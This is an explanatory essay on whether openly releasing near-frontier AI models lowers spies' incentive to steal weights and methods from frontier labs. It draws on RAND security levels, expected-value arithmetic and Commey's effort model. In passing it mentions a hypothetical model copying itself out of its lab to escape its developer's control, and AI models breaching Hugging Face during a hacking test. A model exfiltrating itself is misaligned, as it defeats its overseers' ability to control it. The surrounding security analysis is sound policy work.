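# Does openly releasing near-frontier AI models change the incentive to spy on frontier labs?

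## What can be stolen from an AI lab, and what does an open release give away?

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers, called weights. A computer combines the weights with an input, such as a question, to produce an output, such as an answer. The developer sets the weights by training the model, which means running it on enormous amounts of data and adjusting the numbers until the outputs improve. Most of the companies with the strongest models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Others, many of them Chinese, publish the weights, so that anyone with enough computing power can download and run the model. Models released this way are called open-weight models.

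Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train models at or close to the highest capability yet reached. Governments and competitors have obvious reasons to spy on them. Yet near-frontier models, which are some months behind the best, are now free. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *Hugging Face最新报告* that Hugging Face, a website that hosts more than three million public models, found in autumn 2026 that leading open models reached the scores of top closed ones two to five months later on some benchmarks. People who favour openness argue that this leaves spies little worth stealing. Critics reply that spies will go after whatever the labs still hold back. To judge between them, we need to know what a lab holds, who might want it and why.

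### What weights allow

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research institute RAND singled out weights as the asset to protect because they combine everything expensive about a model: the data, the computing power and the improvements in method. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Reproducing such weights legitimately requires all three ingredients. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture is the layout of the network before training begins, and a thief might infer it from the weights. RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

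That half a cent is the price of a single use, so it makes a stolen model look easier to exploit than it is. One analyst querying the model needs hardware that is modest by a government's standards, but serving the public or running thousands of copies at once takes a data centre. Even a model's owner can run short of computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the Chinese startup Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its capacity.

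Whoever has the weights can also change them. A little further training on chosen examples, known as fine-tuning, can adapt the model to a new task or remove its refusals to help with dangerous ones. The developer can't monitor these changes or take the file back. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists both limits among the distinctive properties of downloadable weights, along with wider access, easier customisation and the ability to run the model locally. All of this also applies to stolen weights, so a thief can do much the same things as a downloader, except that the thief has to hide the source and presumably has the better model.

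### The rest of the inventory

A lab's other major asset is knowledge of how to train or run models better or more cheaply. The unpublished part of this knowledge makes up the lab's algorithmic secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), describes a wider category of algorithmic insights that includes network designs, ways of cleaning training data, techniques for improving a model after its main training, and methods for running it faster. Between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months.

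A thief who steals a model's weights can use that model immediately, but it will become outdated. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains from then on, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Methods are also harder to guard, because an important idea may be simple enough to explain in a short conversation, while weights run to terabytes and can be kept on a few closely monitored servers.

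The table sets out the main things a lab holds and what happens to each when the lab publishes a model's weights.

| Asset | What a thief could do with it | Does an open-weight release disclose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the released model | Run, adapt and copy the model | Fully |
| Architecture of that model | Run the weights; imitate the design | Fully, since nobody could run the model without it |
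| Algorithmic secrets | Train or run later models better or more cheaply | Partly |
| Training code | Repeat the training or reuse the tools | Usually not |
| Training data | Train a similar model | Usually not |
| Chip and data-centre know-how | Build and run large computing clusters | Only what the developer chooses to describe |
| Unreleased models | Use abilities that outsiders do not have | No |
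| Plans | Anticipate launches, spending and contracts | No |
| Customer data and passwords | Spy on users, extort them or break into other systems | No |

"Open source" is a loose name for most of these models because of the two entries marked "usually not". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review by more than 100 experts, describes levels of access, from models nobody outside the company can use, through paid access, to downloadable weights and finally to weights, data and code together. Most public releases stop at the weights. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with the code to run them but not the code to train them. A few projects, such as the BLOOM model, have published the weights, data and code.

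It is less clear how much the weights reveal about a lab's algorithmic secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and self-described hastily written essay, Banerjee expects a thief to learn little beyond the architecture, unless the lab had trained the model on its own internal documents, in which case the thief could ask the model about them. The two views are compatible, because the architecture is itself an innovation, sometimes an important one, but an innovation in training may leave no recoverable trace in the weights.

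In early November 2026, Moonshot AI put the weights of its flagship model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Hugging Face (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) called it the largest open model in the world. After the release, nobody had any reason to steal those weights. RAND likewise argues that securing individual copies of a model has no value once the model is public. Moonshot's next model, its customers' records and its unpublished experiments remained private.

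Developers often publish a technical report with the weights, and much of what they disclose about their methods is in that report, though it is only partial. In the report on DeepSeek-V3, an earlier Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final training run at $5.6 million and noted that this excluded earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Outside analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimated the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Much of that hardware served other purposes, so the gap doesn't measure how much knowledge DeepSeek withheld. It suggests, however, how much work can go into developing a published method, including testing failed ideas that a competitor would pay to avoid trying again.

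All of this concerns the lab that releases the model. When Moonshot publishes a model, OpenAI's weights stay as secret as they were. The free model matters to someone considering stealing from OpenAI because it is a possible substitute for what they would steal. How good a substitute it is depends on the thief's motive.

### Why anyone would spy on a lab

Most of the debate is about acquisition, where the spy's employer wants the technology in order to use it. For that purpose, a free model is a direct alternative to stealing one.

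Spies also try to learn what a rival can do. A government may want to know how strong an unreleased model is (one not offered to the public, though the lab may use it internally or share it with selected partners), how soon a stronger one will follow and whether the military will get it. Test results, budgets or a well-placed employee may be enough to find this out without the weights. An open release lets everyone measure the released model, but it doesn't directly show what else the company has, and it shows even less about other companies' models.

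A state that wants to be able to corrupt a lab's training runs or shut down its data centre during a crisis needs maps of that lab's network, passwords and hidden access to its systems. Openly released models don't provide these. Such sabotage attacks what security specialists call integrity (outsiders cannot alter the data) and availability (the owner can use it when needed), whereas theft attacks confidentiality (outsiders cannot read it). RAND's work on weights and algorithmic insights deals mainly with confidentiality, so a good score on its scale for protection against theft doesn't show that a lab could withstand sabotage.

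One break-in can serve all three motives, and an investigator who finds an intruder in a lab's network may be unable to tell which of them the intruder had.

### Who the thieves are, and what they need

States are best placed to benefit from stolen weights because they can do so without selling anything. A government with its own chips and engineers can run a stolen model in secret for surveillance, hacking or weapons research. Banerjee sees the most value in an unreleased model that speeds up AI research itself. If such a model made a lab's researchers five times as productive, a lagging country that stole it could use it to catch up, though a country without much hardware would gain less.

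**Rival firms** often have the hardware and the staff, but they must worry about customers and courts. A company that sold access to a stolen model could be caught, because the original developer could, for instance, have trained the model to respond unusually to a secret phrase and could then try the phrase on the suspect model. Banerjee also doubts that a thief could undercut the original developer's prices. Firms can instead use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, without access to its weights. In September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of collecting billions of tokens from American models in this way since at least late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*). If the agencies are right, some open-weight models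 already pass on some of the capabilities of closed models, without anyone having stolen the closed models' weights.

**Criminals** could strip the safeguards from a stolen model and use it for fraud or hacking, though they would need rented or stolen computing power to run it. They could also demand a ransom or look for a buyer able to use the file. Banerjee guesses that some states might pay more than $100 million for frontier weights, but doubts the price would stay that high with open models only a couple of months behind.

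**Insiders** start with what the others have to fight for, which is access. An employee can carry a training method out of the building in memory, which is impossible with terabytes of weights. But an employee acting alone can seldom run a frontier model at any scale, so the profit lies in selling to one of the other thieves or in taking the knowledge to a new job. Some insiders, and some hackers, might want no profit at all and simply post the weights online because they believe models should be free. (Banerjee adds an odder suspect, a model that copies itself out of the lab to escape its developer's control.)

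### How strong the locks are, in RAND's terms

RAND uses five security levels to grade a lab's defences by the strongest attacker they could stop. These levels are now common vocabulary in the field, and later work builds on them.

| Security level | Attack the lab could stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic efforts by professional hackers | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
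| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or one employee with access |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

The gaps between levels are large. The most capable states can each mount more than 100 operations a year of the size that level 4 is meant to withstand, but they reserve the largest kind for a handful of targets. Under RAND's definitions, a lab at levels 1 to 4 can "likely" stop the attacks in question, while at level 5 it need only be plausible that the lab can. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in May, is a first version of a detailed standard for level 5. A lab can also protect different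 assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 for its weights and stays at level 2 for its algorithmic insights.

### Has anyone stolen weights?

Bengio and colleagues state that, as of December 2025, there was no confirmed and publicly documented case of weight theft. Public reports up to early December 2026 do not appear to contain one either. Intruders have gained access to other assets, however. *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides*, by the security company ThreatDown, reports that a July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, whose business is distributing free models, affected internal datasets and service credentials. The intruders were OpenAI's models, running in a test of their hacking ability.

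The apparent absence of weight thefts needs two qualifications. First, RAND knew of at least one leak, and arguably a second, after which a leading model of the day could not be recalled, and cited press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in early 2024. Whether these leaks count as theft depends on the definition. Second, a theft by a state might never become public. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of never had. So the public record is good evidence that nobody has openly exploited stolen frontier weights, but much weaker evidence that no intelligence service has a copy.

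### Where a release could make a difference

An open release could reduce what a thief gains by stealing a frontier model. If a free model can do most of the same tasks, the stolen one is worth only the difference between the two, and only during the lead time, the months between when a model is built and when an equally capable open-weight model is released.

An open release could also make theft easier or harder. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. A lab with a shrinking lead might spend more on protecting it, or decide that expensive security is no longer worthwhile.

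An open release could also displace theft, meaning that thieves shift to another target when the first loses value. A state that no longer wants a lab's older weights might instead target an unreleased model, a training method, or an engineer who knows the method.

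## Why would open release leave little worth stealing?

Three arguments about open release and theft are easy to confuse. The futility argument is that spies will get a lab's secrets whatever the lab does, so keeping models closed only deprives allies and small companies of them. The substitution argument is that a free model of similar quality makes a stolen one worth less. The pacification argument is that rivals have no reason to race for something they all have.

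One of these claims can be true while the others are false. Futility concerns a thief's chance of success, whereas substitution concerns what the thief gains by succeeding. A lab with weak security would be well worth robbing if its model were far better than any free one. If free models could do everything the lab's own model could, it might attract no thieves, even with perfect security. So evidence that AI labs are easy to break into doesn't show that open release makes breaking in pointless. Pacification is harder to establish than substitution, because states might keep spying for fear of what a rival is hiding, even when the models they know about are free.

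Most of what prominent advocates have said about theft is about futility.

### Will spies get the secrets anyway?

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made the best-known version of the argument in July 2024, in a letter supporting openness that he published with a new set of Llama models. Meta described the largest as the first open model to reach the frontier. According to TIME, Zuckerberg wrote that China is good at espionage and that most technology companies are far from secure enough to stop it from stealing weights. He thought that if every lab kept its models closed, a few big companies and America's adversaries would probably have the leading models, while startups, universities and small businesses went without. He wrote that closing models "will not work and will only disadvantage the U.S. and its allies". He argued that it would also slow American innovation, making it more likely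 that the country wouldn't lead at all.

Zuckerberg assumes that spies want the models and will get them, so his argument doesn't require spies to lose interest. He is concerned with who else should have the models.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had been ruder about the labs' security four months earlier, in a quarrel on X with Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI. Khosla had defended OpenAI's decision to publish less of its research and had compared AI to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Andreessen replied that security to match would mean strict vetting, constant surveillance of staff and armed guards around the clock. According to Fortune (2024), he said the labs instead had "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", and that Chinese spies could get in by bribing the cleaners to plug in USB sticks.

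Andreessen didn't mean his conclusion that the government must nationalise OpenAI at once. Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'*, reported his clarification that he wanted no government intervention and was mainly pointing out the folly of closed development. His reasoning seems to be that anyone who believed AI was like the bomb would want the state to guard it, so people who don't want that shouldn't use the comparison to justify secrecy. Andreessen's posts are weak evidence about security because he was making a debating point, and the posts that Hetzner quotes describe no break-in. Elon Musk agreed that a state could easily steal OpenAI's intellectual property, but he gave no example either, and he was suing the company at the time.

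In a talk reported by Columbia Business School, Ben Horowitz, the firm's other founder, dismissed the idea that secrecy could secure American leadership, since even the Manhattan Project had failed to prevent espionage. He said that clamping down on research would only slow innovation at home. a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), the firm's summary of a podcast episode, argues more crudely that so many Chinese citizens work at Google and OpenAI that the hope of secrecy "was always a delusion". This treats nationality as evidence of spying, and the summary mentions no case of theft.

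Outside the industry, *Open-Source AI is a National Security Imperative* (2025), a report from the American think tank Third Way, also argues that China's long experience of hacking and spying will make it practically impossible to keep closed models secure indefinitely.

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter of 24 July 2026, contains a milder version of this argument. Its 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz, argue that relying solely on closed models isn't inherently safe, because such models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 200 signatories. They include OpenAI and Google, two of the companies with the most to lose from a theft, but not Anthropic. The signatories don't estimate how likely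 a breach is or claim that open models would make one less attractive. They worry more that a small number of suppliers would create single points of failure.

### If labs leak, should they publish?

In response to Zuckerberg's letter, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, told TIME that Zuckerberg admits hostile actors can easily steal advanced AI, "but his solution is to just give it to them for free". Publishing a model gives them the complete weights on the first day, while theft might fail, take a year, or obtain only part of what the thief needs.

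The argument that withholding a model is futile because spies would steal it anyway is fairly persuasive if one fears only the best spies, but much less so if one also fears criminals and poorer states. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese intelligence has a 70% chance of stealing a certain model before an equally good one becomes free, and that a criminal gang has a 2% chance. Publishing the weights raises each one's chance of getting the model to 100%, which is a modest increase for Chinese intelligence and an enormous one for the gang.

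The Manhattan Project illustrates the same point. Soviet spies infiltrated Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, and Hetzner notes that the stolen secrets helped the Soviet Union build its own arsenal quickly. But the secrets went to one government, which had strong reasons not to share them. The United States did not respond to the theft by publishing the design for everyone.

Publication is also permanent. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, and the signatories of the industry letter both accept this. Theft is permanent too, but a thief has to be discreet about using stolen weights. A Chinese company could build products on published weights openly, with customers, investors and outside developers helping to improve them.

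Zuckerberg could answer that publication is also certain to benefit the startups and universities he wants to help. That is fair, but it shifts the question from whether secrets leak to whether openness does more good than harm, and proof that labs have poor security wouldn't settle the second question.

Weak security at the labs would, if anything, be a reason to improve it. The labs could buy the things Andreessen said they lacked, and a writer in The Cipher Brief concluded that helping AI companies secure their unreleased models is a national security priority. Perhaps no lab can reliably stop a top-priority operation by a leading state, but one at RAND's security level 3 would likely stop crime syndicates and industrial spies. Horowitz's objection that clamping down slows research is more serious than the claim that security can't work, because a lab that falls behind while guarding its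 secrets will soon have nothing worth guarding. The right amount of security then depends on how much it delays the lab and how much it delays the thief, which neither Horowitz nor Andreessen tries to estimate.

Third Way's use of "indefinitely" also leaves open that a lab might keep its weights secret for a while. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. With a gap of that size, a lab needs to keep a model's weights secret only until open models catch up, so defences that delay a thief by half a year could be nearly as good as defences that keep the thief out.

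Distillation is harder to stop, and Third Way singles it out as a threat to closed models. A company that sells access to a model has to show customers its outputs, so guarding the server that holds the weights doesn't prevent distillation. But rivals can distil only a model they can query. Distillation therefore supports the futility argument for models on sale, but not for those a lab keeps entirely to itself.

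Advocates of openness also borrow an argument from software security. In Conversations with Tyler (2024), a podcast recorded that January, Andreessen told the economist Tyler Cowen that hiding a program's code is a bad way to protect it. Hiding the code doesn't remove its flaws, and anyone who steals it, for example through a bribed cleaner with a USB stick, gets a complete list of them. He argued that it is better to publish the code and build it to stay secure when everyone can read it. Third Way makes a similar case from cryptography. The American government published an encryption standard in 1977, and experts came to trust the published methods that others had attacked without success.

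This is sound advice about encryption, but it doesn't carry over to stolen weights. Someone who uses a published encryption method still has a secret key, and knowing the method doesn't help anyone read the messages without it. Open weights have no such key, so anyone with the file and the computers to run it has everything the model can do. Openness may well help outsiders find a model's flaws, as the industry letter also argues, but that benefits users and has no bearing on whether theft matters.

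### What a free alternative takes away from a thief

The claim that free models can substitute for stolen ones bears most directly on a spy's motives, yet prominent advocates of openness say surprisingly little about it. Banerjee states it most clearly, doubting that stolen weights would sell for much because their value "on the margin" is what they add to the models a buyer could get for free.

Banerjee also mentions two drawbacks of theft that strengthen the argument. Labs would tighten their security after a theft, so an attacker might get only one chance, though Banerjee wouldn't be surprised if there turned out to be many. And if the world learned that a state had stolen a frontier model from the United States, that state's diplomatic relations would suffer. Neither drawback shrinks as free models improve, so a government might decide that stealing a model isn't worth the risk even when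 it is still somewhat better than the free ones.

The best evidence that open release leaves little worth stealing comes from computer security. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model because of its hacking ability, giving access only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Yet according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results on the same software by running several older, free open-weight models in parallel. Aisle's argument was that many mediocre searchers who cover all of the code can find as much as a single excellent one who must choose which parts to check. The Japanese developer Sakana AI reported that Fugu, its system for coordinating models, also matched Mythos.

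If this held generally, a government that wanted Mythos for hacking could organise free models better instead of stealing it. But R Street adds that the results don't make Mythos less powerful than advertised, and there are reasons to think the free models were only a partial substitute. The firms examined software that Mythos had already been used on, so they presumably knew there was something to find. An attacker who finds a flaw must also turn it into a working break-in. Epoch AI judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that Mythos was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The free models may therefore have matched Mythos where its lead was smallest. Running many models at once may also take a lot of computing power, which some thieves don't have.

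A few people go much further than Banerjee. Everhem's *Why Chinas AI Theft is a Gift to the West*, a polemical web article, claims in one section that open source has made theft "irrelevant". It argues that China has no reason to risk a major spying operation for the last 5% of a closed model's performance when it can download the first 95%.

The 95% figure is a supposition. Even if it is right, an open model could match a closed one on nineteen tasks out of twenty and fail at the one an intelligence service might want. The same article argues that China's biggest hurdle is a shortage of advanced chips. That shortage could be a good reason not to steal weights, but it would apply even if nobody had ever released an open model.

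No prominent advocate appears to claim that open release removes the incentive to steal. Zuckerberg, Andreessen and Horowitz argue instead that closed labs can't keep their secrets. The signatories of the industry letter don't discuss what spies want, but they expect customers to go on "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" while using cheaper models for the rest. If they are right, open models will take over much of the everyday work, but the best models will still be worth paying for. A thief who needed the best models could presumably still find them worth stealing. Banerjee makes an exception for unreleased models that speed up AI research.

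Zuckerberg's more recent writing counts against substitution. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published in August 2026, he observed that competitors copy innovations within months, but wrote that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable" because people always want the most advanced model, or the most advanced they can get for their money.

This remark is about customers, and a thief who can't sell a stolen model openly would gain less than its legitimate owner. But Zuckerberg then discusses competition between states. He wants export controls on chips to slow foreign labs, and he thinks the American government should perhaps have an advantage in using new systems for a period. If two months' exclusive use of a model is valuable to Washington, it is probably valuable to Beijing too, and a free model released two months later would not replace it.

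Meta's own releases have changed too. In 2024 the company published the largest of its new Llama models. A year later, Zuckerberg was warning about the risks of superintelligence and wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source (Fortune, 2025). Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that, on the day of the August 2026 essay, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open model small enough to run on a personal computer. The company announced only developer access for the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg promises more open releases in the essay, but only of "some" models. A spy could download Muse Glimmer and would still have a reason to want Muse Spark.

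### Would rivals stop racing?

Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay comes closer to pacification than anything else a leading advocate has written. His main idea is that AI is dangerous when few people have it and much safer when everyone does. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win in court even when they were wrong, but if everyone had one, the advantage would cancel out and justice would improve. He applies the same reasoning to hacking. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, they could all repair their own systems.

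Zuckerberg never discusses theft in the essay, though someone could extend his argument to espionage by claiming that if no one can gain an exclusive advantage, no one has a reason to steal one. But the balance he wants is mainly between individuals and large institutions. Among states, he wants the United States and its allies to lead, and a government left behind would have at least as much reason to spy as it has now.

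Zuckerberg's 2024 letter has a similar gap. In it he argued that if everyone has "similar generations of models", governments and institutions with more computing power can restrain bad actors who have less. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, objected in TIME that not all large actors are benevolent, and that authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to entrench their power. Zuckerberg's argument also depends on someone having more computing power. Sharing the weights would move the competition to chips and data centres, which states also spy on.

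Third Way compares OpenAI's secrecy to the secrecy around early research on nuclear fission, and the open releases of Meta, Google and Microsoft to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries. The comparison fits near-frontier releases rather well, but it is not encouraging for the idea that they reduce the incentive to spy. The United States shared reactors but kept its weapons designs secret. The arms race went on, and the sharing didn't make those designs less desirable to other countries.

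Chinese leader Xi Jinping has also used the language of sharing. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) reports that Xi put "openness and common benefit" first among four principles in a July 2026 speech on international AI development. The second was to ensure security and control, and Webster reads the pair as a familiar official insistence on having both. In the remarks Webster quotes, Xi does not suggest that sharing models would reduce spying.

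Some supporters of open models think these models have made the rivalry worse. Fortune (2025) reported that Anjney Midha, then a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, complained at a conference in Riyadh about how fast the open-source ecosystem had "accelerated the race geopolitically". He worried that China was winning and hoped American labs would respond with open models of their own. Horowitz wants the same, because he believes that models carry values and that whoever leads in open models will have an outsized influence on world culture. This race is to supply the world with models, which doesn't itself require spying. But to win it, a company has to build the best free model, and its competitors' unpublished methods would be very useful for that.

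## How does a free model change a thief's calculation?

Suppose a spy agency is deciding whether to steal the weights of a frontier lab's best model. The attempt may fail, so the agency has to multiply the value of the model by the chance of getting it. That value lasts only for the lead time. The agency pays for the operation whether or not it works, and may pay again if someone traces the theft. As a formula:

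*Expected gain = chance of success × monthly value × months until an equal model is free − cost of the attempt − expected punishment*

The monthly value is what the stolen model adds to whatever the agency could use without stealing. The count of months starts when the agency gets the weights, which may be long after the lab finished training them. Expected punishment is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the damage that would follow, such as sanctions.

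The figures in this illustration are invented because spy agencies don't publish real ones. The stolen model is worth $50 million a month, the chance of success is 0.3, and the cost and expected punishment together come to $60 million, except in the last row.

| Case | Chance × value × months | Cost and punishment | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal model free after 12 months | $180m | $60m | +$120m |
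| Equal model free after 3 months | $45m | $60m | −$15m |
| Unreleased model, 6 months ahead of any free one | $90m | $60m | +$30m |
| Equal model free after 3 months, cheaper break-in | $45m | $40m | +$5m |

Cutting the lead from twelve months to three turns a very good bet into a losing one, which illustrates the substitution argument. But the same agency would still profit from stealing an unreleased model with a six-month lead. The last row applies if free models are also good hacking tools. If they cut the cost of the attempt by a third, stealing a model with a three-month lead becomes barely profitable again. Raising the chance of success from 0.3 to just over 0.4 would have the same effect.

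At the $60 million cost, theft breaks even with a lead of four months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lead in hacking at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry later put it at six to seven in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Under these invented values, theft would break even or make a small profit, but slightly different values would change that result.

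The calculation also treats each theft as a separate operation. RAND's example of a level 4 attack takes a year, so an agency that started when a model came out might get the weights after an equal model was free. An agency would do better to stay in the lab's network for a year and copy each new model as the lab finished it. Even if each model led the free ones by only three months, the agency would be ahead of them all year, and its expected gain would return to $120 million. Staying hidden for a year is harder than a quick theft, but in this example the chance of success could fall to 0.1 before the agency lost money.

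### What is a month's lead worth?

The example assumes that every month of the lead is worth $50 million, but the advantage shrinks if the free models catch up gradually. A lead that started at $50 million a month and fell steadily to nothing over a year would bring an expected gain of only $30 million.

On the other hand, a slightly better model may be able to do something that the free one can't do at all. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives an example. The testers gave models 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and scored how far each model got towards a working attack. Kimi K3, which Moonshot was about to release openly, scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking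 a month earlier. But Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

A thief who needed that last stage could not use Kimi K3 instead, whatever its overall score. The evaluators had also switched off the American models' safeguards, which is roughly how a thief would run them. If such an ability were worth $200 million a month, a three-month lead would bring the same expected gain as a year's lead worth $50 million a month.

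This kind of advantage may not last long either. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could build complete attacks without human help. Anthropic's Mythos model had been the first to do this, in April. But an agency that had stolen Mythos in April could have used it to find flaws in other countries' software, and some of those flaws would have stayed useful after August. The formula leaves out benefits like these, which outlast the lead.

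### Thieves with models of their own

A free model matters less to a thief who would soon have had an equal one anyway. Two hypothetical states have the same chance of success and the same costs as before, but the first has strong labs that will match the target in four months, while the second will need two years. If nobody releases an equal model, the expected gain from theft is zero for the first state and $300 million for the second. If an equal model is free after three months, both have an expected loss of $15 million from stealing. The release therefore reduces the expected value of theft by $15 million for the first state and $315 million for the second.

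The second state would probably have fewer skilled hackers and fewer chips, so it would have been less tempted to steal in the first place. Even so, the comparison suggests that open release does least to discourage the states most capable of theft. China is the obvious example, because many of the best free models are Chinese and Beijing could presumably have used them even if the companies had kept them closed. Publishing them changes the options of a Middle Eastern government, for instance, more than it changes China's. An American open-weight model would reduce China's interest in stealing only if it were better than what Chinese labs had.

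Rival firms would have to hide any weights they stole, which already makes stealing them less appealing. Free models probably remove much of the remaining appeal, but not the appeal of stealing a competitor's unpublished methods.

Criminals need less capable models than states do. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that routine hacking no longer requires a frontier model. A gang that wants help with fraud or ordinary break-ins therefore has little reason to steal a lab's model. A gang seeking ransom still has a reason, because it gains whatever the lab will pay to keep its weights private and never has to run the model. Banerjee argues that free models lower the price of stolen weights, which reduces but doesn't remove an insider's incentive to sell them.

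### Effort in Commey's model

Commey (2026) treats some of these differences more formally in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a paper about whether a lab should release a model that has both harmful and beneficial uses. Commey points out that keeping the model closed delays only those who have no other way to get something as good. Other ways include theft, distillation, buying access through intermediaries, building a model independently and using a competitor's free one.

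Commey gives each actor a rate, λ, at which it obtains an adequate substitute. A rate of 0.5 a year means an average wait of two years. If an actor has several independent routes, it uses whichever succeeds first, and the rates add up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state's rate is 0.2 for theft and 0.5 for building its own model. It waits about 17 months on average, and theft comes first 29% of the time. If free releases add a rate of 2 a year, the average wait drops to about four and a half months and theft comes first only 7% of the time, even though the theft rate hasn't changed.

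So far the state's effort is fixed. Commey then lets each actor choose an effort, *e*, which raises its rate from λ₀ to λ₀ + *ke*, where *k* measures how productive the effort is. Having access sooner is worth more, depending on the value of access, *v*, and on ρ, the rate at which the actor discounts the future. Effort costs ½*ce*², so each additional unit costs more than the one before. The actor does best to stop where the next unit would cost as much as it brings in:

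*ce* = *vk* ÷ (λ₀ + *ke* + ρ)²

Commey concludes that actors obtain substitutes faster when access is worth more to them, when their effort is more productive and when it costs less. Commey doesn't examine how free releases affect effort, but the answer follows from the same condition. Free releases raise λ₀, the rate at which a substitute turns up without any effort. This makes the right-hand side of the condition smaller, so the actor puts in less effort. With *v*, *k* and *c* all set to 1 and Commey's discount rate of 0.35, raising λ₀ from 0.5 to 2.5 cuts the optimal effort from about 0.53 to 0.11.

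That is a large fall, but effort never reaches zero, because in this model the first small amount costs almost nothing. In the earlier formula, every attempt has a fixed cost, and theft stops altogether when the expected gain doesn't cover it. Real espionage has both kinds of cost. A deceptive email to an engineer is nearly free, while placing an agent inside a lab can take years. If that is right, free models should discourage expensive operations more than cheap ones.

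Commey also considers a state that already has an adequate substitute, whether through theft, its own work or someone else's release. Withholding the lab's model then doesn't reduce what the state can do, so the state no longer affects the lab's decision. According to Commey, the lab should release the model, with safeguards, if the yearly benefit to users and defenders, minus the yearly harm from other people's misuse, exceeds ρ times the one-off loss from being unable to recall it. A state that already has an equal model also has no reason to steal the lab's.

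A state that can download this year's model may still well want next year's, perhaps as much as it wanted this one. The lab in Commey's analysis has only a single finished model, so the analysis doesn't cover theft of its successor. This is a serious omission if the paper is used to predict espionage. Commey also assumes that a substitute is either adequate or not, and says that partial substitutes would need a more complicated analysis. Kimi K3's results suggest that most near-frontier releases are partial substitutes.

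Commey's baseline assumes that sophisticated adversaries wait a little over a year on average for a substitute, and ordinary defenders about 17 months. These figures are guesses, and Commey lists the real waiting time of sophisticated adversaries among the quantities nobody has measured.

### Does the cost of running a model protect it?

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Oxford researcher Toby Ord gives a reason why stolen weights might lose value even if nobody released weights openly. He considers a future in which labs improve their models mainly by using more computing for inference, the work a model does each time someone uses it. OpenAI had recently shown that o1, its first reasoning model, did better on hard mathematics when it could use more computing on each problem.

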